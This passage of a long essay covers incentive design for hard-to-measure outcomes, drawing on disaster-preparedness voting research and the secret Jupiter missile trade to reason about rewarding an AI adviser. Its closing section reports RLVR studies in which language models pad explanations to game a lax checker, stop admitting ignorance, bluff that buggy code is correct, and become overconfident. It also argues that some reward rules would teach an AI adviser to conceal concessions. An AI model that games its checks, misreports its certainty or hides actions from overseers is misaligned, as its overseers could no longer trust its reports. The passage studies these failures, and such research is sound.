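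His statistics support only part of this, since they show no clear benefit from either autonomy or tight control on verifiable tasks. Devpolicy's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review of the book, goes further and reports that top-down projects did worse even where performance was easier to measure.

Numbers also help an agency defend its budget. Natsios concedes that politicians need simple evidence they can explain to sceptical voters, and PEPFAR could report that two and a half million people were receiving treatment. This protection has limits. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid. By March it had cancelled most of USAID's programmes, including HIV and malaria projects whose results were easy to count, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained. Officials said that USAID wasted money, had little to show for it and did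 not serve American interests. Those complaints are partly about results, but they don't show that hard-to-measure work caused the closure.

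## Disaster preparedness and the voters who do not reward it

The benefit of strengthening a levee is flood damage that never happens, so a government may have nothing to count even after decades, whereas an aid agency can eventually count the children who survive because a clinic opened. In disaster policy, the government is the agent, voters are the principal, and the reward is re-election.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how American voters respond to two kinds of federal spending. Relief spending comes after a disaster and is mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending comes before a disaster and pays for measures that include flood control, firefighter training and earthquake contingency plans. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year,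 and the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

The data cover about 3,100 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra compared the vote share of the president's party in each county at each election with federal disaster spending there in the previous three years. They controlled for the county's usual voting, the national swing, recent disaster damage and the party's previous result. They were therefore testing whether counties where spending rose unusually fast also moved unusually far towards the president's party.

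Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the incumbent party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on relief nationally, or about $122 million over four years, would win about 4,500 votes, which is roughly $27,000 a vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Over the same period, the government's preparedness spending fell from 28 cents to 5 cents for every dollar of relief, and most of the 5 cents was terrorism-related grants to fire departments.

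It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness because its results are hard to see. Relief spending won votes only when it went to individuals. Relief grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris won none, although the results of that work are easy to see. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so these data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness spending if it were paid directly to them.

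Delay doesn't fully explain the pattern either. About 45% of preparedness money went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and voters didn't reward those. They also didn't detectably reward preparedness spending from the previous term when a disaster followed. But in two of the four elections in that comparison, a different party had taken the White House since the government spent the money, so the incumbent party had little claim to the credit.

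### How one dollar prevents fifteen dollars of damage

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They first related the damage in each county to preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more on preparedness went with 0.105% less damage in the current cycle. Nationally, damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of that is $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage prevented per dollar in a single cycle.

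A levee lasts longer than four years, however. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that protection wears out at 6% a year. Over four years these become factors of 1.17 and 1.26, so the total value of all future savings is

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15

The standard error of the 0.105 estimate is 0.042, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about $3 to $27 per dollar, not counting uncertainty in the interest and depreciation rates. Even $3 would make preparedness a good investment on average. The next dollar would probably achieve less than the average dollar, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. The calculation also applies a percentage estimated across counties to the national total, which assumes that preparedness works equally well where damage is heaviest.

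The effect of preparedness is also hard to measure because places often prepare after a disaster, when damage usually falls anyway. When Healy and Malhotra accounted for earlier damage and relief, the estimated effect shrank by about a fifth. They could make this correction because they had thousands of counties to compare.

### Voters who want prevention

French mayors seem to face the same incentives as American presidents. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster reduced their chances of winning. Prevention plans limited the damage to municipal budgets but did not win the mayors any votes.

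Yet Americans say they want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when the pandemic was less on people's minds, found similar priorities.

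People give up nothing by answering a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness on general-election ballots, and voters approved nine. That 82% approval rate is higher than the 75% for legislative referendums in general, though some of the preparedness votes came soon after a disaster.

These findings can be reconciled with the election returns. Survey respondents have just read that a governor paid for prevention, which few real voters know, and a referendum names the project on the ballot paper. Gilens and colleagues claim only that voters reward prevention more when it is as noticeable as relief. If they are right, voters value both kinds of spending but mostly hear about relief, much like a homeowner who wants both quality and punctuality but can measure only punctuality.

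A federal programme called Project Impact offers some support for this. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere, though they could not rule out that other differences between the counties explained the gap. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators wrongly think voters care more about relief than preparedness.

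Publicity might not be enough if voters distrust the politicians spending the money. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model politicians whose motives voters can't observe. Fully rational voters in this model know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but re-elect them anyway and would punish an incumbent who spent more. Gilens and colleagues' respondents were less suspicious, and few found the risk of misspent money a compelling reason to prefer relief.

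### Why a well-meaning government favours visible results

India has largely prevented famines since independence, but not chronic malnutrition, which kills far more people. In *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, Mani and Mukand (2007) explain such contrasts with a model in which voters are rational and want both problems solved.

The players are a government in office, its voters and a random challenger. The government divides effort, including money, between two public goods. Here good *A* can stand for relief and good *B* for preparedness. The results are

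*z*ₐ = *τ* + *e*ₐ + *ε*ₐ and *z*_b = *τ* + *e*_b + *ε*_b

where *e* is effort, *τ* is the government's ability and *ε* is noise. Preparedness is noisier, because its results depend on where and when storms strike. Voters see the results but not the effort. Nobody knows *τ*, not even the government, though everyone starts with the same estimate of it.

The winner faces no further election and, in the basic version, makes no effort, so voters want whoever is more able. To judge the government's ability, they subtract the expected effort from each result, then average the two remainders with their original estimate, weighting each of the three in proportion to its precision, *h*, which is one divided by the variance. Relief gets a weight of *h*ₐ/*H* and preparedness gets *h*_b/*H*, where *H* is the sum of the three precisions.

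Voters then re-elect the government if its estimated ability exceeds the challenger's by enough to offset any difference in charisma. This difference is random, with every value between −*c*₀ and *c*₀ equally likely. Holding office is worth *R*, and an election takes place with probability *D*. The government raises its effort on each good until the marginal cost equals the gain in expected reward:

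*C*ₐ = (*R*·*D*/2*c*₀)·(*h*ₐ/*H*) and *C*_b = (*R*·*D*/2*c*₀)·(*h*_b/*H*)

Dividing one equation by the other gives *C*ₐ/*C*_b = *h*ₐ/*h*_b. This condition does not depend on how much voters value the two goods, so the government would favour the visible good even if that good did nothing for voters.

In equilibrium, voters expect this behaviour and allow for it, so the government gains no reputation from it. But the government would lose reputation if it moved a unit of effort from relief to preparedness. Voters would blame the worse relief on low ability, and the better preparedness wouldn't make up for this because they would attribute more of that improvement to luck.

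Suppose the precisions are 4 for relief, 1 for preparedness and 1 for the original estimate. Let *R*·*D*/2*c*₀ be 12 and let effort cost ½(*e*ₐ² + *e*_b²). The government then puts 8 units of effort into relief and 2 into preparedness. A well-meaning official who also values each unit of either good at 4 would put in 12 and 6. The public is better off, but relief still gets twice as much effort as preparedness even though the two are equally valuable. Mani and Mukand confirm that their result still holds when the government cares about outcomes as well as office. Only an official indifferent to re-election would divide the effort evenly, and an official who expects to govern better than the challenger has a public-spirited reason to want re-election.

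In Holmström and Milgrom's model, noise matters only if the agent dislikes risk. Here the government is indifferent to risk, but noise still matters because voters give less weight to noisy results, since they can learn less about the government's ability from them. A designer could create the same bias in an AI adviser by choosing between versions of it based on whichever results best separate good versions from bad ones.

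Mani and Mukand point out that Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of weak incentives is also hard to apply, because the winner of an election takes everything. In the example, doubling the probability of an election doubles the efforts to 16 and 4, so the public gets more of both goods but the gap widens. In an extension of the model, the gap narrows again once a country is democratic enough. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) applies similar reasoning to security, where governments have an incentive to overspend on measures voters can see, such as airport checks, at the expense of less visible work.

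### A benefit in year 12 and a four-year score

Suppose a flood barrier will prevent 100 units of loss in year 12, and relief after a small storm is worth 10 units in year 2. An adviser scored on the first four years gets 10 for recommending relief and 0 for recommending the barrier. A government would have to discount the future by about 26% a year to prefer the relief, which is more than ordinary impatience would explain.

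Even if we try to correct this by scoring the adviser over 15 years, the score depends on what the scorer thinks would have happened without the barrier. Suppose the year-12 flood would have caused a loss of 120 without the barrier and causes 20 with it. The record contains only the loss of 20, which a mild flood could have caused with no barrier.

| Scoring window | Estimated loss without the barrier | Score for the barrier | Score for relief |
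|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Not needed | 0 | 10 |
| 15 years | None available | 0 | 10 |
| 15 years | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 years | 120 | 100 | 10 |

Scoring the adviser on recorded losses from a single flood wouldn't avoid the problem. The country with the barrier would get −20, while a luckier neighbour with no barrier and a mild flood might get −15. Over many comparable floods the luck would average out, and comparing places with and without barriers would supply the missing estimate. Healy and Malhotra used this approach with more than 9,000 observations, and their result still ranges from $3 to $27. A foreign ministry, with one country and a handful of crises, would have far fewer cases to compare. Predicting the long-run result from early indicators would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to establish that the indicators predict prevented losses.

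### Checking resilience before the disaster

Engineers can assess a flood barrier before a flood by inspecting it against a standard or by running a *stress test*, which calculates what would happen in an imagined storm. An insurer may also charge less once the barrier is in place. If a severe flood has a 5% chance each year and the barrier would prevent 100 units of loss, its expected benefit is 5 units a year. If annual premiums fell by this amount, a barrier finished at the start of the four-year window would score 20, twice the score for relief.

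This works best for hazards with a long record. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) describes a 2010 National Research Council review of the US Department of Homeland Security. The review committee praised the department's methods for natural hazards, which used extensive data and had passed empirical tests, but found none of its methods for counterterrorism adequate. Resilience in foreign policy is often closer to counterterrorism, because a hostile state, unlike a storm, can plan around whatever the stress test left out, especially if the results are public.

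Insurance prices cover only part of the risk. Healy and Malhotra cite figures showing that between 20% and 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance in the mid-1990s. Governments also override insurers' warnings. California temporarily stopped insurers from refusing to renew home policies in areas exposed to wildfire, which protected homeowners but also muted a sign that their homes were becoming riskier. (According to *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities*, this had no overall effect on support for incumbents.)

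Long quiet periods can also mislead people about risk. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue that when people understand a risk poorly, good experiences can lead them to underestimate it and rationally take too little care. A stress test or an insurance price based on the same quiet years could underestimate the risk too.

Even a correct warning may earn no reward. In January 2005, experts described the flood risk in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". The state acted on a large scale only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern, although the two surveys worded the question differently.

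The designer of an AI adviser has an advantage over these voters, because the designer can reward the adviser for recommending flood barriers that pass an engineering inspection, even in years without a flood. But that reward would give the adviser no reason to recommend the evacuation drills, or the working relationships between neighbouring governments, that matter when water overtops the barriers.

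## The secret missile trade that ended the Cuban crisis

A government can tell people it has strengthened a levee and lose nothing, but in October 1962 the United States settled a nuclear crisis partly through a concession it was willing to make only in secret. The Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy had responded with a naval blockade and demanded their removal. The United States had its own nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private promise from Kennedy to remove the Jupiters.

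### What Robert Kennedy told the ambassador

The crisis was at its most dangerous on Saturday 27 October. The missile bases in Cuba were almost ready, an American reconnaissance pilot had been shot down and killed over the island, and Khrushchev had just added the removal of the Jupiters to his demands. That evening Kennedy sent Khrushchev a formal letter that offered the no-invasion pledge and left out Turkey. He also sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to talk to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

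Dobrynin reported the conversation to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy warned him that if the United States bombed the bases, the Soviet Union would hit back somewhere in Europe and millions would die. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the main difficulty was publicity, because NATO had formally approved the Jupiters and announcing their removal now would "seriously tear apart NATO". The United States would need four to five months to withdraw them, and the president could not discuss it publicly. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, but called this a request and not an ultimatum.

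Only nine American officials knew of the offer, according to Burr and Nuti in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalls that any Soviet reference to the assurance would have cancelled it, in one of the participants' accounts of the meeting collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

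Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October and tried to get the trade in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed his letter back. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes him as saying that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career". *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that Robert Kennedy did confirm the "understanding" aloud. Khrushchev therefore had to rely on a spoken promise, although he could have exposed Kennedy for breaking it.

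American crews began dismantling the Jupiters in Turkey on 15 April 1963 and took down the last one on 24 April, just under six months after the meeting. To secure the withdrawal, according to the National Security Archive (2023), Washington offered Turkey more military aid and sent a submarine armed with newer Polaris missiles to visit the port of Izmir. Washington also removed the Jupiters from Italy, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous, and told both allies that it was modernising NATO's forces. The State Department advised against stopping people from photographing the trucks. Anyone could check that the missiles had gone, but outsiders couldn't check why.

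### Why a leader may accept in private what he would refuse in public

Theories of crisis bargaining used to favour public threats, which are more credible because a leader who makes one and then backs down looks weak at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the threatened leader has a domestic audience too, and may suffer at home for giving way. A private threat is less credible, because the leader who makes it can drop it without embarrassment. But it also lets the threatened leader give way without embarrassment, and Kurizaki uses a model to show that it can therefore be as effective as a fully credible public threat. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarises the point as a wish not to arouse public sentiment in the threatened state.

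A simplified version shows how the two effects offset each other. Let the demand itself cost the defender *g*, let visibly giving way cost a further *s* at home, and let war cost *w*. If the defender thinks the challenger will fight with probability *p*, giving way in public is better than resisting when

*g* + *s* < *p*·*w*

In private, *s* drops out. Suppose *g* is 20, *s* is 30 and *w* is 100. A public threat then works only if the defender thinks war is more than 50% likely, while a private threat works if the defender thinks it is more than 20% likely. If *s* is 90, the defender won't give way in public even if war is certain, because *g* + *s* is 110, which is more than *w*. A private threat still works if the defender thinks it is 40% likely to be serious.

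Secrecy fails in this example if the defender thinks the chance of war, *p*, is below 20% or a leak is too likely. If the probability of a leak is *q*, the expected embarrassment is *q*·*s*. When *s* is 90 and *p* is 40%, the defender stops giving way once *q* exceeds about 22%. Leaks can also do other damage. In the model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), signalling makes conflict less likely to begin, but a small chance of publicity makes the conflicts that do begin last longer, because publicity leaves a record of failed reconciliation.

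Secrecy also doesn't help a defender whose concession everyone can see, and Khrushchev couldn't hide ships carrying missiles home. It shielded Kennedy most, since he was giving way to a Soviet demand over Turkey. But the secret offer was still useful to Khrushchev because, as Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen explained, he could tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership that the missiles in Turkey would go. Each leader could then back down in front of the audience that mattered most to him. Open bargaining might have made this harder. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* finds that war can result when both sides commit themselves publicly to gain leverage, even if neither is uncertain about the other.

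### Three ways to score the trade

Suppose a designer had to reward an AI adviser for its recommendation on 27 October. The historian Philip Nash calls the Jupiter trade the first arms reduction agreement of the Cold War, but it was only verbal, so an adviser rewarded for the number of signed treaties would get nothing for it. Rewards for public concessions won, verifiable acts by the counterparty, or the avoidance of war look more promising.

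The table compares them by average score over many such crises, using invented numbers. Suppose that a threat plus the no-invasion pledge gets the missiles out of Cuba 60% of the time, and that also offering to give up the Jupiters, secretly or openly, raises this to 80%. If the two sides don't settle, neither concedes anything, and war follows half the time. The first rule gives 10 points for a Soviet withdrawal, subtracts 2 for the pledge, and subtracts 5 for giving up the Jupiters if the scorer knows about it. The second rule gives 10 points for a withdrawal, and the third gives 10 for avoiding war.

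| Reward rule | Threat and pledge | With a secret offer | With an open offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public concessions, while the secret holds | 4.8 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Public concessions, once the secret is out | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Verifiable acts by the counterparty | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| War avoided | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The first rule penalises the secret offer only after disclosure. Until then, the offer scores higher than either alternative. An adviser trained this way would therefore learn to hide concessions rather than avoid them, and it might concede far more than the Jupiter missiles.

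The second and third rules both favour making the offer, but they give no reason to keep it secret. Robert Kennedy wanted secrecy to protect NATO's confidence in the United States, which neither rule counts because it is neither a Soviet act nor the absence of war. If the president refuses to trade openly, though, the adviser may have only the secret trade to recommend. A rule that rewards peace will then favour secret means even though nobody outside the talks can check them. Some diplomats would accept that. E-International Relations' *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem* describes a common view that the more important the outcome, the more secrecy and deception it can justify. But the same rule would reward a secret promise to abandon an ally just as much if that promise kept the peace.

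These averages also don't show how little evidence a single crisis provides. Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that the offer raises the chance of withdrawal from 60% to 80% and that it makes no difference. After seeing one offer followed by a withdrawal, the designer should be only 57% confident that the offer helps. Reliably telling the two possibilities apart would take roughly 80 crises with an offer and 80 without. None of the three rules could have distinguished a good secret offer from luck in 1962.

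Collecting the evidence could spoil the offer. If each of nine people has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one does is about 17%. If forty engineers and auditors with the same chance also read the training record, it rises to 63%, well above the level at which the defender in the example stops giving way. The designer could wait until disclosure was harmless, but that could take a long time. Kennedy's advisers were still denying the trade long after the last Jupiter missile was removed.

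### What the public record taught

For years, published accounts said that firmness had won the crisis. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account, with Kennedy's secret help. It quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk: "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." The article also attacked Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, for wanting to trade bases. According to research cited by the National Security Archive, Kennedy himself had pencilled in the line comparing Stevenson's position to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. In the traditional version, as the History News Network describes it, Kennedy accepted Khrushchev's first letter, which had not mentioned Turkey, and ignored the second.

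Primary sources were also unreliable. In his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published posthumously in 1969, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no bargain over Turkey. Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted at a 1989 conference in Moscow that he had removed a "very explicit" statement that the Jupiters were part of the deal. John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of removing the missiles, said in an oral history that the removal had nothing to do with the crisis. He was apparently sincere, because the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had refused to tell him why he was getting the job.

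The political scientist Graham Allison inferred a trade in 1971, and Khrushchev stated it flatly in memoirs published in 1974. But American officials admitted it only in the late 1980s, and Dobrynin's cable became public after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The false account was persuasive partly because the public threats were real. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) models how a visible action can divert suspicion from a hidden one. In one illustration, a government uses public action half the time and, independently, covert action half the time. Either raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%, and both together raise it to 75%. Covert action is exposed half the time. An audience that sees a success, but no public action and no exposure, should estimate a 50% chance that the government acted covertly. If the audience also sees public action, its estimate should fall to 43%. If governments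 that act covertly usually avoid acting in public, seeing public action can lower the estimate from 62% to 23%.

Joseph and Malis suggest that Kennedy's tough statements worked partly by giving outsiders a reason to believe that Khrushchev had backed down out of fear. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein note that Robert Kennedy weakened the threat when he told Dobrynin that the Soviet Union would retaliate. They think the combination of threat and concession succeeded where a threat alone might have failed. The threat may still have mattered, but nobody can rerun the crisis without it to find out how much.

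An adviser trained on the public record would overestimate how often bare threats succeed, even with data from many crises. Suppose a government makes a threat in each of a hundred crises and adds a secret offer in half of them. At the success rates used earlier, the record would show a hundred bare threats, 70 of them successful, although a bare threat actually succeeds only 60% of the time. It would also contain no examples of secret offers. A model trained today can learn from Sorensen's confession, but no equivalent is available yet for last year's crisis. Even for 1962, Burr and Nuti report that dozens of relevant documents remain classified and that Rusk's records of his telephone calls have not survived.

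### Whose interests the secret served

Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that keeping the missile trade secret protected NATO, but when he returned Khrushchev's letter he spoke of the risk to his own career. Both motives were probably genuine, and both were reasons for secrecy. This makes the episode a problematic example for an AI adviser, because one that learns to recommend secrecy when it serves the country will often be recommending it when it also serves the officials who read the advice.

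The secret also kept people from judging a decision that affected them. McNamara and Rusk told Congress there had been no deal. Italy's prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara directly and got the same answer. Turkey's defence minister, who complained that losing the Jupiters would leave his country in a condition of "aloneness", didn't know what Washington had received for them. *Back Channel Negotiation* treats the tension between secrecy and the openness people expect in a democracy as permanent. Johnson became president thirteen months after the crisis without having been told how it ended, so the false lesson could mislead the government as well as the public.

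The success of the Jupiter trade is a poor guide to how often quiet diplomacy works. On 26 October, the day before Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, American officials drafted a top-secret cable proposing that Brazil's ambassador in Havana approach Fidel Castro. Unredacted's *RFK Papers Unveil Original Draft Cable Showing Kennedy's Secret Approach to Castro* (2012) explains that the aim was to get the missiles out and establish relations with a peaceful Cuba. The missiles left because of the settlement with Moscow, and the United States and Cuba did not restore diplomatic relations until 2015. Historians took more than forty years to uncover the details of this approach, longer than they took to establish the Jupiter trade. Secret failures are therefore missing from the record too, and an adviser that assumed a hidden offer behind every peaceful settlement would probably overrate such offers.

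## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

Researchers can train copies of one language model on different rewards and compare the results. They have done this mostly with mathematics, logic and programming, where a program can check the answers. Their experiments show how rewarding only right answers affects other qualities, such as a model's willingness to admit ignorance.

### One round of training

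In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer against a key and gives it a reward of 1 if it matches or 0 if it doesn't. The model attempts each problem several times, say eight, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random.

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets an adjusted score of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm makes attempts with positive adjusted scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

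The score applies to the whole attempt, so a quality that isn't itself rewarded, such as a clear explanation, becomes more common only if it tends to appear in attempts that pass.

An answer of "I don't know" never passes the check. Suppose a right answer scores 1, anything else scores 0, and guesses are right 20% of the time. In a group of eight attempts, with five guesses (one of them right) and three admissions of ignorance, the average score is 0.125. Relative to that average, the right guess gets +0.875 and the other seven attempts get −0.125. The five guesses therefore average +0.075 and the admissions of ignorance average −0.125, so training makes the model guess more. This would happen even if only one guess in a hundred were right, because this kind of reward treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out.

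### A checker that errs and a reward that leaves something out

RLVR can neglect or harm a quality the designer cares about in three ways. The checker can accept answers that fail at what it is meant to test. The reward can omit the quality, so that training does nothing to improve it. Or the rewarded behaviour can displace the quality, as when a model learns to guess instead of saying "I don't know". For the ministry, counting a treaty that neither side means to keep would be a checker error. A reward that counted only real treaties would still omit trust, and if the adviser won those treaties by threats, it would also displace trust.

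Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared a checker error with an omission on a task where they could compute the correct answers exactly. A small language model had to decide whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and name the features of the request that determined the decision. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out which features mattered in each. The true score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the features the model named match the ones that mattered. It was 0.731 before reinforcement learning began.

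| What the reward measured | Checker's final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| How well the stated reasons match the real ones | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Whether the stated reasons are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The checker in the second row could not detect padding. The trained model learned to make sure it cited enough features by citing too many, such as eight where three would do. Its explanations got worse while the checker's score approached the maximum. This decline occurred in all ten repetitions, though its size varied a lot.

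The reward in the last row ignored the explanations, and they hardly changed. The main effect of leaving them out was that the model missed an improvement it could have made, from 0.731 to 0.871. This result may understate the harm such an omission can do, because the decisions were so easy that every attempt soon passed, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. With harder decisions, training would have kept changing the model, and the explanations might have drifted further.

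Training can also amplify mistakes that the checker accepts. Moya and colleagues show that, other things being equal, the more often a model makes such a mistake, the more strongly training reinforces it, because the model generates its own training examples.

### Why models stopped admitting ignorance

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 answerable competition maths problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In one, somebody erases a number from a run of consecutive integers, and the question gives the average of the remaining numbers but no longer gives the first number in the run. A model with ordinary training assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

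Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of a set of 600 unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% after training, though none of the four had refused often to begin with. The training set contained no unanswerable problems, so the models were never rewarded for guessing at one. They had learned on answerable problems that refusing earns no reward, and the habit of answering carried over to unanswerable ones.

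Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. Trained with the same algorithm, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on primary-school maths was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The smallest of the four models hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

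The same model also refused to answer 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Another AI model wrote the unanswerable problems, and about 13% of a sample were faulty, so the training may also have rewarded the model for refusing some sound questions.

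How much must a designer pay to keep an honest answer from disappearing? Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with models that review computer programs. The model can call a program correct, which no finite set of tests can prove. Or it can call the program buggy and supply an input on which it fails, which a test can confirm. Suppose that "correct" always earns *b*, that a confirmed bug earns *r*, and that the model's bug reports succeed with probability *p*. Faced with a buggy program, the model earns *b* for sure by bluffing and *p*·*r* on average by reporting the bug. Honesty should therefore survive when

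*p*·*r* / *b* > 1

One of their models supplied a valid failing input in 73.5% of its bug reports. If both verdicts get the same reward, the ratio is 0.735, and training should teach the model to call buggy programs correct. If a confirmed bug gets 1.5 times the reward, the ratio is 1.10, and the model should keep reporting bugs.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups with small models, including logic puzzles and a version of school maths that rewards "I don't know". They define collapse as the model giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases that call for it. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, but runs with a ratio below 1 usually did unless the model's honest attempts improved fast enough to push the ratio back above 1.

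To confirm that those runs recovered because the model improved, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded honest attempts at random, at the untrained model's success rate, so the average reward was the same at the start but improving earned nothing extra. On logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, but it collapsed in all four runs with the lottery.

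Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also did harm. At a reward ratio of 3, two code-reviewing models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct and called the rest buggy. An adviser rewarded too heavily for warnings would presumably also raise false alarms.

The logic puzzles also suggest that a model can stop answering honestly without losing its knowledge of the right answer. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity, and it still recovered the right verdict after the model's honesty had collapsed.

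### A model that is always certain

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Damani and colleagues tested how RLVR affects calibration by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so a well-calibrated model would report lower confidence on them.

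One copy earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another copy earned the same reward but also stated its confidence *q*, a number between 0 and 1, and lost (*q* − 1)² if the answer was right or *q*² if it was wrong. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the second copy does best on average by stating *q* = *p*, which earns it *p*². An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence and −0.6 if it states 100%. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

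Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. Zero is perfect.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
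| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with RLVR, which rewarded only right answers, improved the model's calibration on the trained task and worsened it on the others. The model had expressed a little doubt before training, but afterward it seems to have been certain of every answer. It was wrong 37% of the time on the trained task and 46% of the time on the others, and its calibration errors were also 37% and 46%, as they would be if it always claimed 100% confidence. Calibration on the trained task therefore improved only because the model got more answers right.

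The loss was small, and part of it came from how the researchers prompted the model. When they told the copy trained on right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on the other tasks fell to 0.39, about the same as the original model's.

This experiment and the one on refusals both changed the reward while keeping the starting model fixed, so they are good evidence that the reward made the difference. In both cases, the missing quality could be scored once somebody thought of it. The researchers knew which problems had no answer and could check whether confidence was justified against an answer key, but a ministry has no equivalent for scoring trust.

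### Imitation can have the same effect

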